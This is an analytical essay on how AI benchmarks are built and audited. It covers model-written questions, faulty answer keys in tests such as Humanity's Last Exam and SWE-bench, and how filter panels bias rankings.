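Accuracy was four to eight points lower without the orchestrator, so the worse test looked harder. The check is clearly useful, but GPT-4o rejected most of the unchecked problems while Gemini accepted nearly all of them, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which was right. A drop in other models' accuracy wouldn't settle this either, because a problem with a wrong answer key would lower their accuracy too.

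*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses people as referees. One model writes a mathematics question and an answer. Seven other models try the question, and any of them can object that it is badly posed or that the first model's answer is wrong. If an objection holds, the question is discarded. Otherwise the first model examines each of the other answers and either accepts it or points to a specific error. The two models may debate the error, and the remaining models vote on it. If the vote isn't unanimous, a person with a postgraduate degree decides.

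An answer counts as correct if nobody has shown that it contains an error. The idea is that checking one alleged mistake is much easier than checking a long proof. This standard is weaker than knowing that the answer is right.

Eight models were each asked to write one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, then among the leading models, succeeded in all 44. GPT-3.5 succeeded in eight, even with five attempts per field. The project produced 271 of the 352 planned questions, using about $2,300 of model access and 90 hours of human work, or roughly $8.50 and 20 minutes per question. Romero Diaz and colleagues, working alone, needed not much more time, at 26 minutes per successful question, but their mathematics was far less advanced. In the main run, people ruled on only 17 objections to the questions themselves, so they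 never checked most of the answer keys.

The questions separated strong models from weak ones, and the resulting ranking agreed well with scores on mathematics competitions. However, the top four models solved between 84% and 100% of one another's questions, with an average of 96%. Because a model has to answer its own questions correctly, the procedure favours questions that comparable models can answer too. A benchmark made this way may be close to saturation for the strongest models as soon as it is finished.

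### Aiming for the limit of a model's ability

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) look for items that a model passes about half the time, a method they call Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. Such items are useful for measuring a model's ability, while searching for failures is a poor way to measure it. In the simplest version of item response theory, one answer carries information p(1 − p) about a model's ability, where p is its chance of passing. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95% or 5%, so it takes about five items at 95% or 5% to learn as much as from one at 50%.

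The search starts with a simple request, such as a writing task, and adds complications, such as a length limit. The target model tries the result several times. If it passes a share p̂ of the attempts, the item earns a reward of

1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|,

which is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0 at either extreme. When items turn out too easy, the search tends to add more complications, and when they are too hard it adds fewer. It also returns more often to requests and complications that have worked before.

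Nine reference models then try each item 40 times, which puts all the items on a common scale of difficulty. A new model first answers items from this bank, and the search for new items runs only if the model is stronger or weaker than the bank can measure. Wang and colleagues tested five models from families outside the reference group in four areas, including refusing harmful requests and resisting pressure to agree with a user. Seven of the 20 model-area pairs fell outside the bank's range. They completed the search for six of these and found about 50 new items each time. At least 47 items in each batch also produced usable results on the reference models, so the items did not work only on the target model.

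The two aims reward different mistakes by the item writer. If an answer key is wrong, a good model fails every time, so the item seems ideal in a search for failures but worthless in a search for the boundary. An ambiguous item can score well in the boundary search. For example, the raindrop question earns the maximum reward if a model picks the hamburger bun half the time and "different shapes" the other half. Models also write and judge many of the items, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated trials don't remove a judge's systematic errors.

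Boundary items are useful for comparing models, but a team that wants to prevent harm may care more about rare failures. If a model fails a question only once in a thousand attempts, the boundary search would discard that question as too easy.

### Whether people should still write the questions

The argument for having people write benchmarks is that they think of kinds of questions models would not propose, are better at getting the answer key right, and make mistakes that are independent of those of the models being tested. On this view, a trustworthy benchmark needs new questions, correct keys and independence.

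The first premise is plausible for choosing what to test. AdaTest's model extends topics that a user has started, the evaluator in adaptive task elicitation begins with an existing dataset, and the boundary search combines requests and complications from fixed lists. Given the coach item, such a system could write fifty more notices with revised times, but someone had to hear from the parents before that item could be written. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey, says that AdaTest++ uses people's strength in forming general categories and testing hypotheses.

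For individual questions, the evidence points the other way. Experts explored a wider range of behaviour with AdaTest than with CheckList. One expert could discover that the classifier understood "I really liked this place" but not "I really like this place", a difference few people would think to test. The same classifier had error rates of only 0% to 4% on CheckList's own tests of clearly positive and negated statements. Most of this evidence comes from older models, and current ones may well be better at proposing new topics too.

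Models can often make mistakes when they draft answer keys, as the raindrop question and the problems that GPT-4o rejected show, but people make many errors too. In the last two rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, checkers confirmed only 49% of the apparent model errors, and the audit of Humanity's First Exam removed 115 families that had already passed a human test. Marro and colleagues argue that people will become unable to write or verify questions at the limit of what models can do. In their experiment, the strongest models always produced a question that survived criticism, but the critics were other models, which may have missed errors. The case for having people check answer keys seems stronger than the case for having them write questions, but it weakens when the checkers can't follow the answer.

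Independence is the hardest to replace. In the mathematics experiment, other models gave 1,819 answers to valid questions, and the author accepted about 1,200 of them. Nobody else checked those accepted answers, so nobody would notice a misconception that the author and the solver shared. The choice of student can also affect the result. When Yoa and colleagues gave the three roles to models from different companies, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the student and scored 4.4 points below its average on the single-model sets. None of the other six models in that comparison lost more than 2.5 points.

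Models from the same family as the one that wrote the questions don't necessarily have an advantage, though. On the set made by GPT-4o, GPT models averaged 70% and all others 56%, but the others averaged 71% when three weak models were excluded. Human authors aren't fully independent of a model either when they try their questions on it as they write. The crowd workers, for example, stopped asking BERT about dates.

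Even if all three premises are true, they don't require a person to write every question. Someone can choose the topics, let a model draft the questions, and have people who haven't seen the proposed answers solve them. To find out what this approach loses, a team could give the same topics to human writers and to a model, mix the resulting questions, and compare how many pass a blind human check and how many are still hard for models that neither side used. None of these projects made that comparison.

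## Telling a hard question from a faulty one

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because it is faulty, and the score is the same either way. A question is faulty if a wrong mark on it does not show that the model lacks the skill being tested. The invented question about the school coach could be faulty in at least four ways. The answer key could list 8:15 instead of 7:55. The wording could be ambiguous, as in the first draft, which left one reader unsure whether 8:15 already allowed for the roadworks. The notice could omit essential information, for example by saying that the coach leaves twenty minutes earlier than last week without giving last week's time. Or the grading program could reject "five to eight" because it accepts only "7:55".

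### How keeping failures concentrates faults

Suppose writers draft 1,000 questions, 30 of which (3%) are faulty, and models fail all 30. Suppose the models also fail 10% of the 970 sound questions, or 97. If the writers keep only the questions the models fail, they keep 127, and 24% of those are faulty.

Now suppose that better models solve 98% of the sound drafts. They fail only about 19, so the team keeps about 49 questions, and 61% of those are faulty. The writers have made no more mistakes than before, but the team now discards more of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones.

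If f is the share of faulty drafts and s is the share of sound drafts that the models solve, the share of faulty items among those kept is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s)).

This assumes that models fail every faulty draft. They sometimes pass one, because they make the same mistake as the author or happen to read an ambiguous question the way the author did. If they fail only half of the faulty drafts, the two shares drop to 13% and 44%. But 3% may be too low for writers who work at the edge of their own knowledge or keep redrafting until the models fail, since every redraft can introduce a fault. Adding models to the panel doesn't help, because if every model has to fail a question, each extra one removes some sound questions but few faulty ones.

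Human review lowers these shares, but how far depends on the models. If reviewers catch 80% of the faulty questions and mistakenly reject 10% of the sound ones, 6% of the surviving questions are faulty with the weaker models and 26% with the stronger ones. To get below 5% with the stronger models, reviewers would have to catch 29 of the 30 faulty questions, even if they never rejected a sound one. A review process that worked well for one generation of models can therefore be inadequate for the next.

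### How Humanity's Last Exam was made

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected the questions for Humanity's Last Exam from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. Contributors had to supply an answer and a written solution with each question.

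Contributors first had to try their questions on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions without an image on two more OpenAI models as well. Every model had to fail a short-answer question for it to pass. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered it correctly, since that might have been a lucky guess. If 3% of the roughly 70,000 attempts had been faulty and the models had failed them all, faulty questions would have made up 16% of the roughly 13,000 that reached human reviewers. This estimate is rough because some attempts may have been new versions of the same question.

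Each question then received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees, who suggested improvements. A second round of review determined which questions were accepted, producing 2,700 public questions and a separate private set. But Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. One of the published questions asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A reviewer can see in five minutes that this question has a definite answer, but may well need longer to check whether the question writer's answer is right.

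After release in January 2025, the organisers invited the public to report errors and paid students to solve a sample of the questions in full. They also removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web, and replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve. In April 2025 they finalised the public test at 2,500 questions.

The highest of the first published scores was 13.4%, by o3-mini, which answered only the questions without images. Even the models used to filter the questions scored above zero, partly because a model can give a different answer on a second try. The best score on the organisers' leaderboard is now 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points, and the second best is 46.5%.

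### What the audits found

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, describes how FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions with independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on the interpretation of the question or the evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at about 29% and reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set.

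The organisers replied with lower estimates. They had already carried out two audits of 300 questions each. They used the first to find and fix common faults, then drew a new sample for the second. Experts examined each question, and its author could answer their objections. By the end, experts still disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. With 300 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 20%. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions put the rate at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

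Much of the dispute is about what counts as an error. Phan and colleagues argue that a lone reviewer can miss decisive evidence, such as a decades-old paper that supports the answer, and that some answers come from contributors' unpublished experiments. Both points are fair. Flagging a question after one objection also catches more sound questions as the number of reviewers grows. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound questions, independently of one another, at least one will object to 14%. But contributors want to keep their questions and know more about the subject than most reviewers, so letting them reply probably also keeps some questions with wrong answers. The true error rate for biology and chemistry is plausibly between 18% and 30%. Even 18% is high for a test that people use to compare models whose scores differ by a few points.

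In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, checked all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts weighed this evidence and passed 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two separate teams of experts and several models proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and internal experts chose or combined them. This gave 1,143 revised questions and left 689 that the team could neither confirm nor correct.

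More than 27% of the exam is sound, because many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written solution, which has no effect on a model's score. The 689 uncertain questions include many from engineering and the humanities, because the team attempted repairs only in subjects where it thought experts could settle the answer. Most faulty answer keys were wrong rather than incomplete or badly formatted. For example, one key named the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage that causes complete paralysis of the nerve controlling most eye movements.

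Other corrections are more debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts the next words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The answer in the original key was less than 100% of the time, because the hardware performs the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 100%, which is what the mathematics gives. A model that answered 100% was marked wrong under the original key, but the question's writer may have been describing what happens on a computer. The original question was probably ambiguous as well as hard.

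### What the corrections did to the scores

The table shows results for text-only questions, averaged over five runs. "Revised questions" are those where the team changed the question or the answer. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected | Other questions, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
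| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

We can also use the table to estimate how many questions the team revised. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the revised questions and 9.95 points overall, so the revised questions should make up about 26% of the total (9.95/38.0). The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. These estimates are well above the organisers' 15.4%, though some revisions only repaired notation that a good solver might have understood anyway.

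Models solved between 8% and 20% of these faulty questions before the corrections, though the simple arithmetic counts them all as failures. Models still failed them far more often than the other questions.

The corrections raised every score by about 8 to 12 points but left the models in the same order, apart from separating two that had been tied. The original exam was therefore reasonably good for ranking these seven models, but its scores understated how much expert knowledge they had.

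Oddly, though, every model does better on the corrected questions than on those the team left alone, and Grok 4.1 does much better, with 43% compared with 24%. One possible reason is that the questions left alone include the uncertain ones, many of which may still have wrong keys. The method may also favour corrections that agree with models. The team used models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so it was more likely to notice a wrong key when models had the right answer than when they shared the question writer's mistake. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it. There is no sign that Alibaba favoured its own model, since Qwen3-Max gained about as much as the others.

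A fixed number of faults also matters more as models improve. If 15.4% of the 2,500 answer keys are wrong, 385 questions are affected. If a model is marked wrong on all 385, those questions account for 17% of its apparent mistakes when it scores 8%, and 34% when it scores 54.8%. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

The organisers now maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they update in response to error reports. For the September 2026 release, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. This can increase the share of faulty questions again. Removing 500 questions that models solve from a test with 385 faulty ones raises the faulty share from 15.4% to 19%, unless the replacements are cleaner. In the same month, the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%. Artificial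 Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now includes HLE-Diamond in its main index of model performance and lists the original exam as a legacy test.

### Faults in expert mathematics and programming tests

Even without a rushed review, careful experts can produce many faulty questions. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that usually take a specialist hours or days, and expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a new version addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 147 of the original 350. Since most of these problems could be repaired, the difficulty seems to have been getting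 every detail right rather than thinking of a good problem.

In programming benchmarks, the fault is often in the grader. SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from a real software project and runs the project's tests on the model's fix. Those tests were written for the original developer's fix, so a model can repair the bug and still fail because the tests require a particular function name or error message that isn't in the bug report.

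In 2024, OpenAI tried to separate hard tasks from faulty ones by asking 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. It rejected 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because of vague bug reports or unfair tests, and selected 500 of the rest for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that this benchmark had lost its value too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). We can't apply that percentage to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the tasks that were most likely to be faulty. But those 82 tasks alone are 16% of the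 benchmark's 500, even though three developers had approved each one.

High scores on this benchmark are therefore also suspect. Digital Applied (2026) reports 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. If the tests were unchanged, the model failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required, since a capable programmer will often make the same choices as the original developer. It may also have remembered the original fix from its training data. A model that solves the problem independently can therefore fail an unfair test that a model that has seen the answer passes.

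### Ways to catch faulty items

The most direct check is to have someone solve the question without seeing the answer key. This works well for questions that people find easy, but much less well for hard ones. Take the 127 questions from the first example, 30 of them faulty, and suppose that a second expert solves 60% of the sound ones. The expert will disagree with the key on all 30 faulty questions and on about 39 sound ones. If the team discards all of these, it gets a clean test of 58 questions but loses the 40% of sound questions that people find hardest. Asking more experts doesn't solve this if they all lack the same piece of knowledge.

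Instead of discarding these questions, the team can show both answers to a third expert, who decides which is right. But the third expert may trust whoever argues better, and experts may disagree about what the question meant, as in the speculative decoding example. The safest response in such cases is to rewrite the question and test it again on both people and models. Some questions will become easy once they are clear, and the team should be willing to drop them.

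Item statistics can show which questions to check first. On a sound question, strong models should usually do better than weak ones. If a writer has entered 8:15 as the key to the coach question, the opposite may happen. Suppose four of the five weakest models answer 8:15 and get the mark, but only one of the five strongest does. The strong group's score minus the weak group's is 20% minus 80%, or −60 percentage points, and in item response theory the question would have a negative discrimination value. Someone should then reread the notice and the key.

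With only ten models, though, many of these warnings will be false. If every model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the difference will be −60 points or lower about 5% of the time by luck. That would flag more than 130 sound questions in a test of 2,500. A sound trick question can also produce a negative difference if it exploits something that only strong models have learned.

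The statistic is useless for questions that every model fails, which are the questions a strict filter keeps. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson analysed the answers of 29 models to 513 questions from the exam. All 29 got the same 85 questions wrong. If they had guessed independently among five options, we would expect all of them to miss only about one question. The models must be drawn to the same wrong options, or some of those options must be right and the key wrong. The scores can't distinguish these cases, and the researchers had to leave all 85 questions out of their statistical model. The options the models chose would be a better guide to which keys need rechecking.

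Public error reports bring in specialists whom the organisers could never have hired, but they are unreliable as the only safeguard. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam stopped their error-reporting programme in March 2025, four months before FutureHouse published its much higher error estimate. People are most likely to report an error after a model they trust gives an answer that the test marks wrong. Few will investigate a question that models seem to get right, so wrong answer keys that match the models' mistakes can survive for years.

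Auditors can find those errors by checking questions drawn at random, whether or not models pass them. The organisers drew two random samples of 300 questions, which were large enough to show that the problem was serious. But a sample only estimates how many keys are wrong, and somebody still has to find the wrong keys outside it.

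## Whether the filter is fair to the models it used

Even a question with a correct key can distort a comparison if it is in the test because one of the compared models got it wrong. In the invented school-notice example, the team started with sixty new notices and dropped the twenty that every checking model got right. The strongest checking model got 30 of the sixty right, but only 10 of the remaining forty. Suppose a new model, which took no part in the checking, also gets 30 of the sixty right, including 12 of the twenty that were dropped. It then scores 18 out of forty, or 45%, against 25% for the strongest checking model, although the two did equally well on the original sixty.

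### Why a model's own vote can't help it

Suppose a panel of four models, A to D, answers six questions. A question stays in the test if fewer than half of the panel (at most one model) gets it right. The last two columns show which questions stay with A on the panel and which would stay if a fifth model, E, replaced A.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Stays if A votes | Stays if E votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
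| 1 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | yes | yes |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | yes | yes |
| 3 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | yes | no |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | no | yes |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | right | right | no | no |
| 6 | right | right | right | right | right | no | no |

A and E each answer four of the six questions correctly. When A votes, the test consists of questions 1, 2 and 3, and A scores one out of three while E scores two. If E votes instead, question 4 replaces question 3, and A scores two while E scores one.

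A's vote matters only on questions that exactly one of B, C and D gets right. If A gets such a question wrong, the question stays and adds a zero to A's results. If A gets it right, the question goes, and A loses a point it would have had. Neither outcome can raise A's average. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that this holds for any panel, any threshold and any set of questions. The loss from voting, compared with leaving the seat to the outside model, is

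(e × s + l × (1 − s)) / n,

where e is the number of questions that stay only if A votes, l is the number that stay only if E votes, n is the size of the test when A votes, and s is A's score when E votes. Here e and l are both 1, n is 3 and s is 2/3, so A loses 1/3. No part of the formula can be negative.

The proof covers only the answers the filter used. If A tries the questions again, it may get question 3 right, and the part of the penalty due to bad luck disappears. The rest reflects a real weakness of A's, but the comparison still favors E because the test was built around A's weaknesses and not E's. Only experiments can show how much of the penalty remains.

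### Eighteen models as filters

Phang and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether the filter is fair to the models it used in 2021. They used each of 18 language models both as a filter and as a model under test. Their four datasets were the inference tests SNLI and MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

Their filter, adapted from an algorithm called AFLite, removes questions that are easy for one model. The researchers first trained that model on a small part of the task's training data and used it to turn every question into a list of numbers. They then fitted many simple classifiers, each on a random part of the training data, to predict the answer from those numbers. If enough of the classifiers predicted the answer to a test question correctly, the algorithm removed the question. It repeated this until a round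 removed few more training examples. Most of the questions it removed went in the first round.

Before filtering, most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The order of the models also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for ranking models, or that the strongest filters bring every model's score so close to chance that a few lucky answers decide the order. Results on the two multiple-choice sets fit the second explanation, since most models stayed well above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order also varied.

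In another of their results, nearly every model ranked several places lower than on the unfiltered test when the filter used the same pretrained base as the model under test. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. No model rose, so noise is a poor explanation, because random reshuffling would have moved some models up. The researchers had also trained the models under test separately from the versions that did the filtering, so the tested models' own answers were not used in the filter. Sharing a base was apparently enough to lower a model's rank.

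Five crowdworkers had labelled each question in the inference tests, and they also agreed less often on the questions the filter kept, especially when the filter used a strong model. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A filter can therefore be unfair to the model it uses and also concentrate faulty questions, and correcting one problem doesn't correct the other.

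The researchers also ran a smaller test on questions that people had written to fool a live model. On the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, most models scored about as well as guessing. RoBERTa-Large, the kind of model those rounds had targeted, scored clearly below that. A model does worse than guessing when it tends to pick wrong answers, and a test made from RoBERTa's mistakes would contain many questions where RoBERTa does so. The reading questions from *Beat the AI* gave broadly similar results. But only two of the models in the study had been the writers' targets, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about human-written tests.

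### How large the penalty is

Li measured the penalty using stored answers to MMLU and to BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. For each panel size, Li drew 100 random panels and replaced one member of each with an outside model. The penalty is how much better that member scored when it was replaced than when the outside model replaced a different member.

With eight voting models, a voting model lost 4.07 points on BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU. The loss fell to 0.39 points on BigCodeBench with 96 voting models, and to 1.03 on MMLU with 64.

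Larger panels help because each model's vote decides a smaller share of the questions. Suppose that the questions range evenly from those no model can solve to those every model can solve. In a panel of eight, the number of other members who get a question right is then equally likely to be anything from zero to seven, so one model's vote decides about one question in eight. In a panel of 96, it decides about one in 96. The penalty on BigCodeBench fell almost in inverse proportion to panel size. On MMLU it fell more slowly, by a factor of about six when the panel had eight times as many models.

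Large panels are also more likely to contain several models from the same family, such as Llama or Qwen. When Li replaced a model together with the others from its family on the panel, the MMLU penalty with 64 voting models was about 1.7 points rather than 1.0. The part of the penalty that came from those related models did not shrink steadily as panels grew.

Li tested whether the penalty also affects answers that were not used as votes. BigCodeBench poses each task in two formats, one with a detailed description of the program and one with a short instruction. When panels of eight models voted with their answers to the detailed format, members lost 4.05 points on that format and 1.24 on the other. Across panel sizes, and with the formats reversed, about a third of the penalty carried over to the format not used for voting. The rest may have come from luck or from difficulties specific to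 one format.

Li next looked at models that had never voted but had relatives on the panel. Li compared two kinds of eight-model panel. The first had four members from the same line, and the second kept one of those four and replaced the other three with models from lines not yet on the panel. Non-voting models from the line with four members scored 0.66 points lower (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80) on the test that the first kind of panel produced, relative to unrelated models of similar ability. Li detected the effect in six of seven lines, and it was just under one point at most.

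The size of the penalty depends a great deal on whether a benchmark reuses the voting answers as scores or runs the models again. A four-point penalty is enough to change the order of many neighbouring models on a leaderboard, while two-thirds of a point rarely matters unless two models are nearly tied.

### The questions that MMLU-Pro kept

Unlike the random panels, which are experiments, MMLU-Pro is a benchmark that developers have used. Its makers started partly from MMLU, removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and reviewed the rest. Four of the eight models belonged to the Llama-2 family. Li matched questions by wording and found that 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 were still in MMLU-Pro.

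Five of the eight filter models had stored answers to the original MMLU from runs that the filter had not used. On the kept questions, these five scored an average of 1.68 points lower than other systems of similar overall accuracy. Most of the gap came from Llama-2-13b, which scored 5.36 points lower. The other four scored about 0.8 points lower on average, though one of them, Yi-6B, scored about a point higher than its comparison group. On MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which has up to ten options instead of four, the estimated gap was similar, at 1.57 points. But when Li drew groups of the same size from other systems, 14% of them showed a gap at least that large, so the MMLU-Pro result is weak evidence of a penalty.

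The order of the models changed a lot, mostly near the bottom. Li compared the five filter models and 70 systems not derived from them. Of the 2,775 possible pairs, 261 changed order between the full set and the kept questions, compared with 16 to 39 for random selections with the same number of questions per subject. None of these reversals was statistically established. Many of the systems scored close to chance on the kept questions, so luck could easily reorder them. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30%, seven of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random selections. This supports the second explanation that Phang and colleagues gave for their unstable rankings.

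The result was different when Li added 79 systems that other developers had built from the filter models. Li now found 36 established reversals, and in every one a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b fell behind. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain this. Of 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated system, 315 changed order, compared with only 34 to 44 in random selections of questions matched for subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the correct answer.

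The filter probably didn't distort the ranking of the better unrelated models much, but it may well have been unfair to small models built on Llama-2. Li can't establish that the panel caused this, because the published benchmark doesn't show which questions the filter removed and which the later review removed. The matched selections were also slightly easier than the real one.

Li's other results also have limits, as they are exploratory and use one stored run per model and format. Li drew the panels at random, while benchmark makers choose theirs and usually pick strong models. Li inferred each model's line from its name. The panel experiments cover two benchmarks with thresholds near half, so the exact figures may not apply to stricter rules like the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which accepted a short-answer question only if every model failed it.

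### Two cases where the penalty is hard to see

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a filter effect in *JMedEthicBench* and concluded that there was none. The benchmark tests whether models refuse Japanese requests that violate medical ethics. A request stayed in if at least two of five models refused it. The concern here was that the filter would favor those five models, because a refusal that helped keep a request in the test also added a point to that model's score.

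Of the five models used in the filter, only Claude Sonnet 4 was also in the final evaluation. It scored 9.06 out of 10, below the 9.36 of Claude Opus 4.1, which the filter did not use. This is weak evidence about the filter's fairness, because nobody knows how far apart the two would have been without it. The researchers had also turned the requests into longer conversations before scoring, so the scored answers were different from the ones used for filtering.

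Liu and colleagues then compared 15 models from the five companies or model families on the panel with three from elsewhere. Claude and GPT models scored well above the outside models, Qwen models about the same, and Gemini and DeepSeek models somewhat below. The difference was not significant in a test across models (p = 0.30). But the 95% interval for the average difference ran from 0.03 to 2.11 points in favour of the panel's families, so an advantage of two points on a ten-point scale remains possible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that three outside models are too few for a powerful test. They reasonably suggest that Claude and GPT models were safer, but this comparison can't separate that explanation from a filter effect.

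Another of their checks does suggest that which model wrote a test can affect scores. After adjusting for the average score of each model and each question, they found that Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by a Claude model than on the others. Gemini and Qwen models showed no such difference. The researchers rightly count this as evidence against an advantage for familiar material, but a disadvantage is also the kind of effect they were trying to rule out.

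The second case is a filter with a single voting model. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) filtered 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges to remove those that a model could answer without seeing the question text. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the four options, in eight random orders, and the filter removed every question that the model answered correctly at least five times. This left 8,128.

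Without seeing the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the kept set, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. On a sample of the removed questions, Haiku scored 80.0% and GPT-5.6 scored 78.9%. The filter therefore removed what Haiku could exploit but left much of what GPT-5.6 could. Scores also fell more for models that tended to pick the same options as Haiku. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models, but 0.58 without one model that chose the first option almost every time.

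The penalty is much less visible when the models can read the question. In that condition, Haiku scored 80.5% on the removed questions and 57.5% on the kept ones, a drop of 23 points. Three of the twelve other models dropped further. This comparison uses a sample of 600 questions, so it could miss a penalty of a few points, but it fits Li's finding that much of the loss occurs only in the condition in which a model voted.

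### What maintainers can do about it

A larger panel reduces the weight of each vote, but few teams could find 96 strong models. If more than half the panel are weak models that can solve only easy questions, a rule that keeps questions fewer than half the panel can solve will let in questions that all the strong models find easy.

Choosing panel members from different lines seems more practical. This reduced the disadvantage of the line that had dominated the panel, while lines that gained a member lost at most about a quarter of a point on average. Li did not test whether a varied panel gives a more accurate ranking overall. Phang and colleagues also suggest combining several filter models, but note that the filter would still favour questions on which people disagree.

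Maintainers can also use one group of models to choose the questions and another to produce the scores, so that no model is penalized for its own part in choosing the questions. But a team usually wants its strongest models for both jobs. This problem eases with time, because new models come out after the filter has run. Of the 18 models in the main results of Humanity's First Exam, 16 came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions.

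Those new models still have relatives on the panel. Three of the seven models that checked the exam's variants were from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and OpenAI's models then took four of the top six places. This could be because the filter disadvantaged companies with more models on the panel, or because OpenAI's models were better. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right and Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4%. If relatives of panel models lose less than a point, as on BigCodeBench, the filter would account for only a small part of that gap. A breakdown of which panel models failed each question would allow a better check.

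Choosing questions with one set of models and scoring another doesn't make a close ranking secure either. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) split models into two halves according to who released them, used one half to choose questions and scored the other, then swapped the two. They kept the half of each benchmark on which families such as Llama and Qwen differed least after accounting for ability, rather than the hardest questions, and preserved the mix of subjects and difficulty.

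The overall ranking barely changed. But in four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs of models from different families swapped places if they had been within one point of each other. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than when the same number of questions was selected at random. The fifth benchmark showed no increase over random selection, and no family gained consistently across benchmarks. A lead of less than one point can therefore depend on the choice of questions, even when neither model was used to choose them.

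Reporting panel members separately takes almost no extra work. A leaderboard can mark the models that voted and their close relatives, and note whether their scores come from the same answers used in the vote. Li also recommends publishing the rule, how it handles ties and how each model answered each candidate question. Readers can then see which comparisons to distrust, though the scores remain uncorrected. If a panel member still beats an outsider on the answers used in the vote, its lead is probably real, since its own vote can't have raised its score. If it loses by three points, the result is weak evidence about which model is better.

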